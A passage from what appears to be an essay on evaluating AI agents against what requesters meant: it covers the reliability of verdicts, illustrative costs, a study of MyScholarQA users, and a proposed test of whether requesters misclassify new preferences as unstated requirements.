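If mistakes are independent, a match rate of 0.82 means that each verdict is right about 90% of the time, by the earlier formula for repeated judgments. This figure is rough because samples of 20 are small. The counts in the table are rough too, since eight cases in 100 could easily come from a true rate anywhere between 4% and 15%.

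At the earlier invented prices of $5 for six minutes of a requester's time and $1 for a check, the records cost $500, the checks $100, the verdicts $500, the questions about the 32 conflicts $160 and the repeated judgments $200. The total is $1,460, almost three times the price of verdicts alone. The extra expense isn't worthwhile for an evaluator who only wants to know which of two agents people prefer.

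### The untested steps

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to trying the first three steps with real requesters. Its system, MyScholarQA, writes reports on scientific literature. In interviews, 21 users of such tools asked it a question, and it proposed actions it could take in the report, such as adding a section on a particular topic. They chose and edited these actions before it wrote anything, then rated the result. The approved list is a kind of prior record, though the system suggested most of it.

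These users were satisfied with 73% of the profiles, actions and reports. They also found nine kinds of flaw that the automatic evaluation had missed, such as proposed actions that drifted away from the question. When Balepur and colleagues had language models predict the users' ratings, the models never did better than always guessing the most common rating. For work this personal, a model may not adequately replace the requester in the third step.

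There is much less evidence for the fourth step. METR's rejection categories don't separate old requirements from new preferences. Li and colleagues' labels for requirements come closer, but a language model assigns them, and the requesters are simulated. There seems to be no published evaluation in which real requesters sorted their own complaints into "meant but unsaid" and "new", or repeated the sorting a week later to see whether their answers changed.

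Requesters may well sort their complaints wrongly, because a person who has just formed a preference can sincerely believe she always had it. Evaluators could test this by having half of the requesters answer specific questions before the work arrives, such as whether a fifty-minute drive would be too far, without showing the answers to the agent. Suppose these requesters later mark 40 complaints on the same points as "meant but unsaid", and their earlier answers support only 24 of them. The mark is then right 60% of the time. At that rate, about three of the eight complaints marked this way in the table would be new preferences, and the share of tasks on which the agent did what the requester meant would rise by about three points.

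The questions might also plant requirements that people would never have thought of. If the other half of the requesters complain about long drives much less often than the people who answered the question, the evaluator's question prompted some of the complaints.
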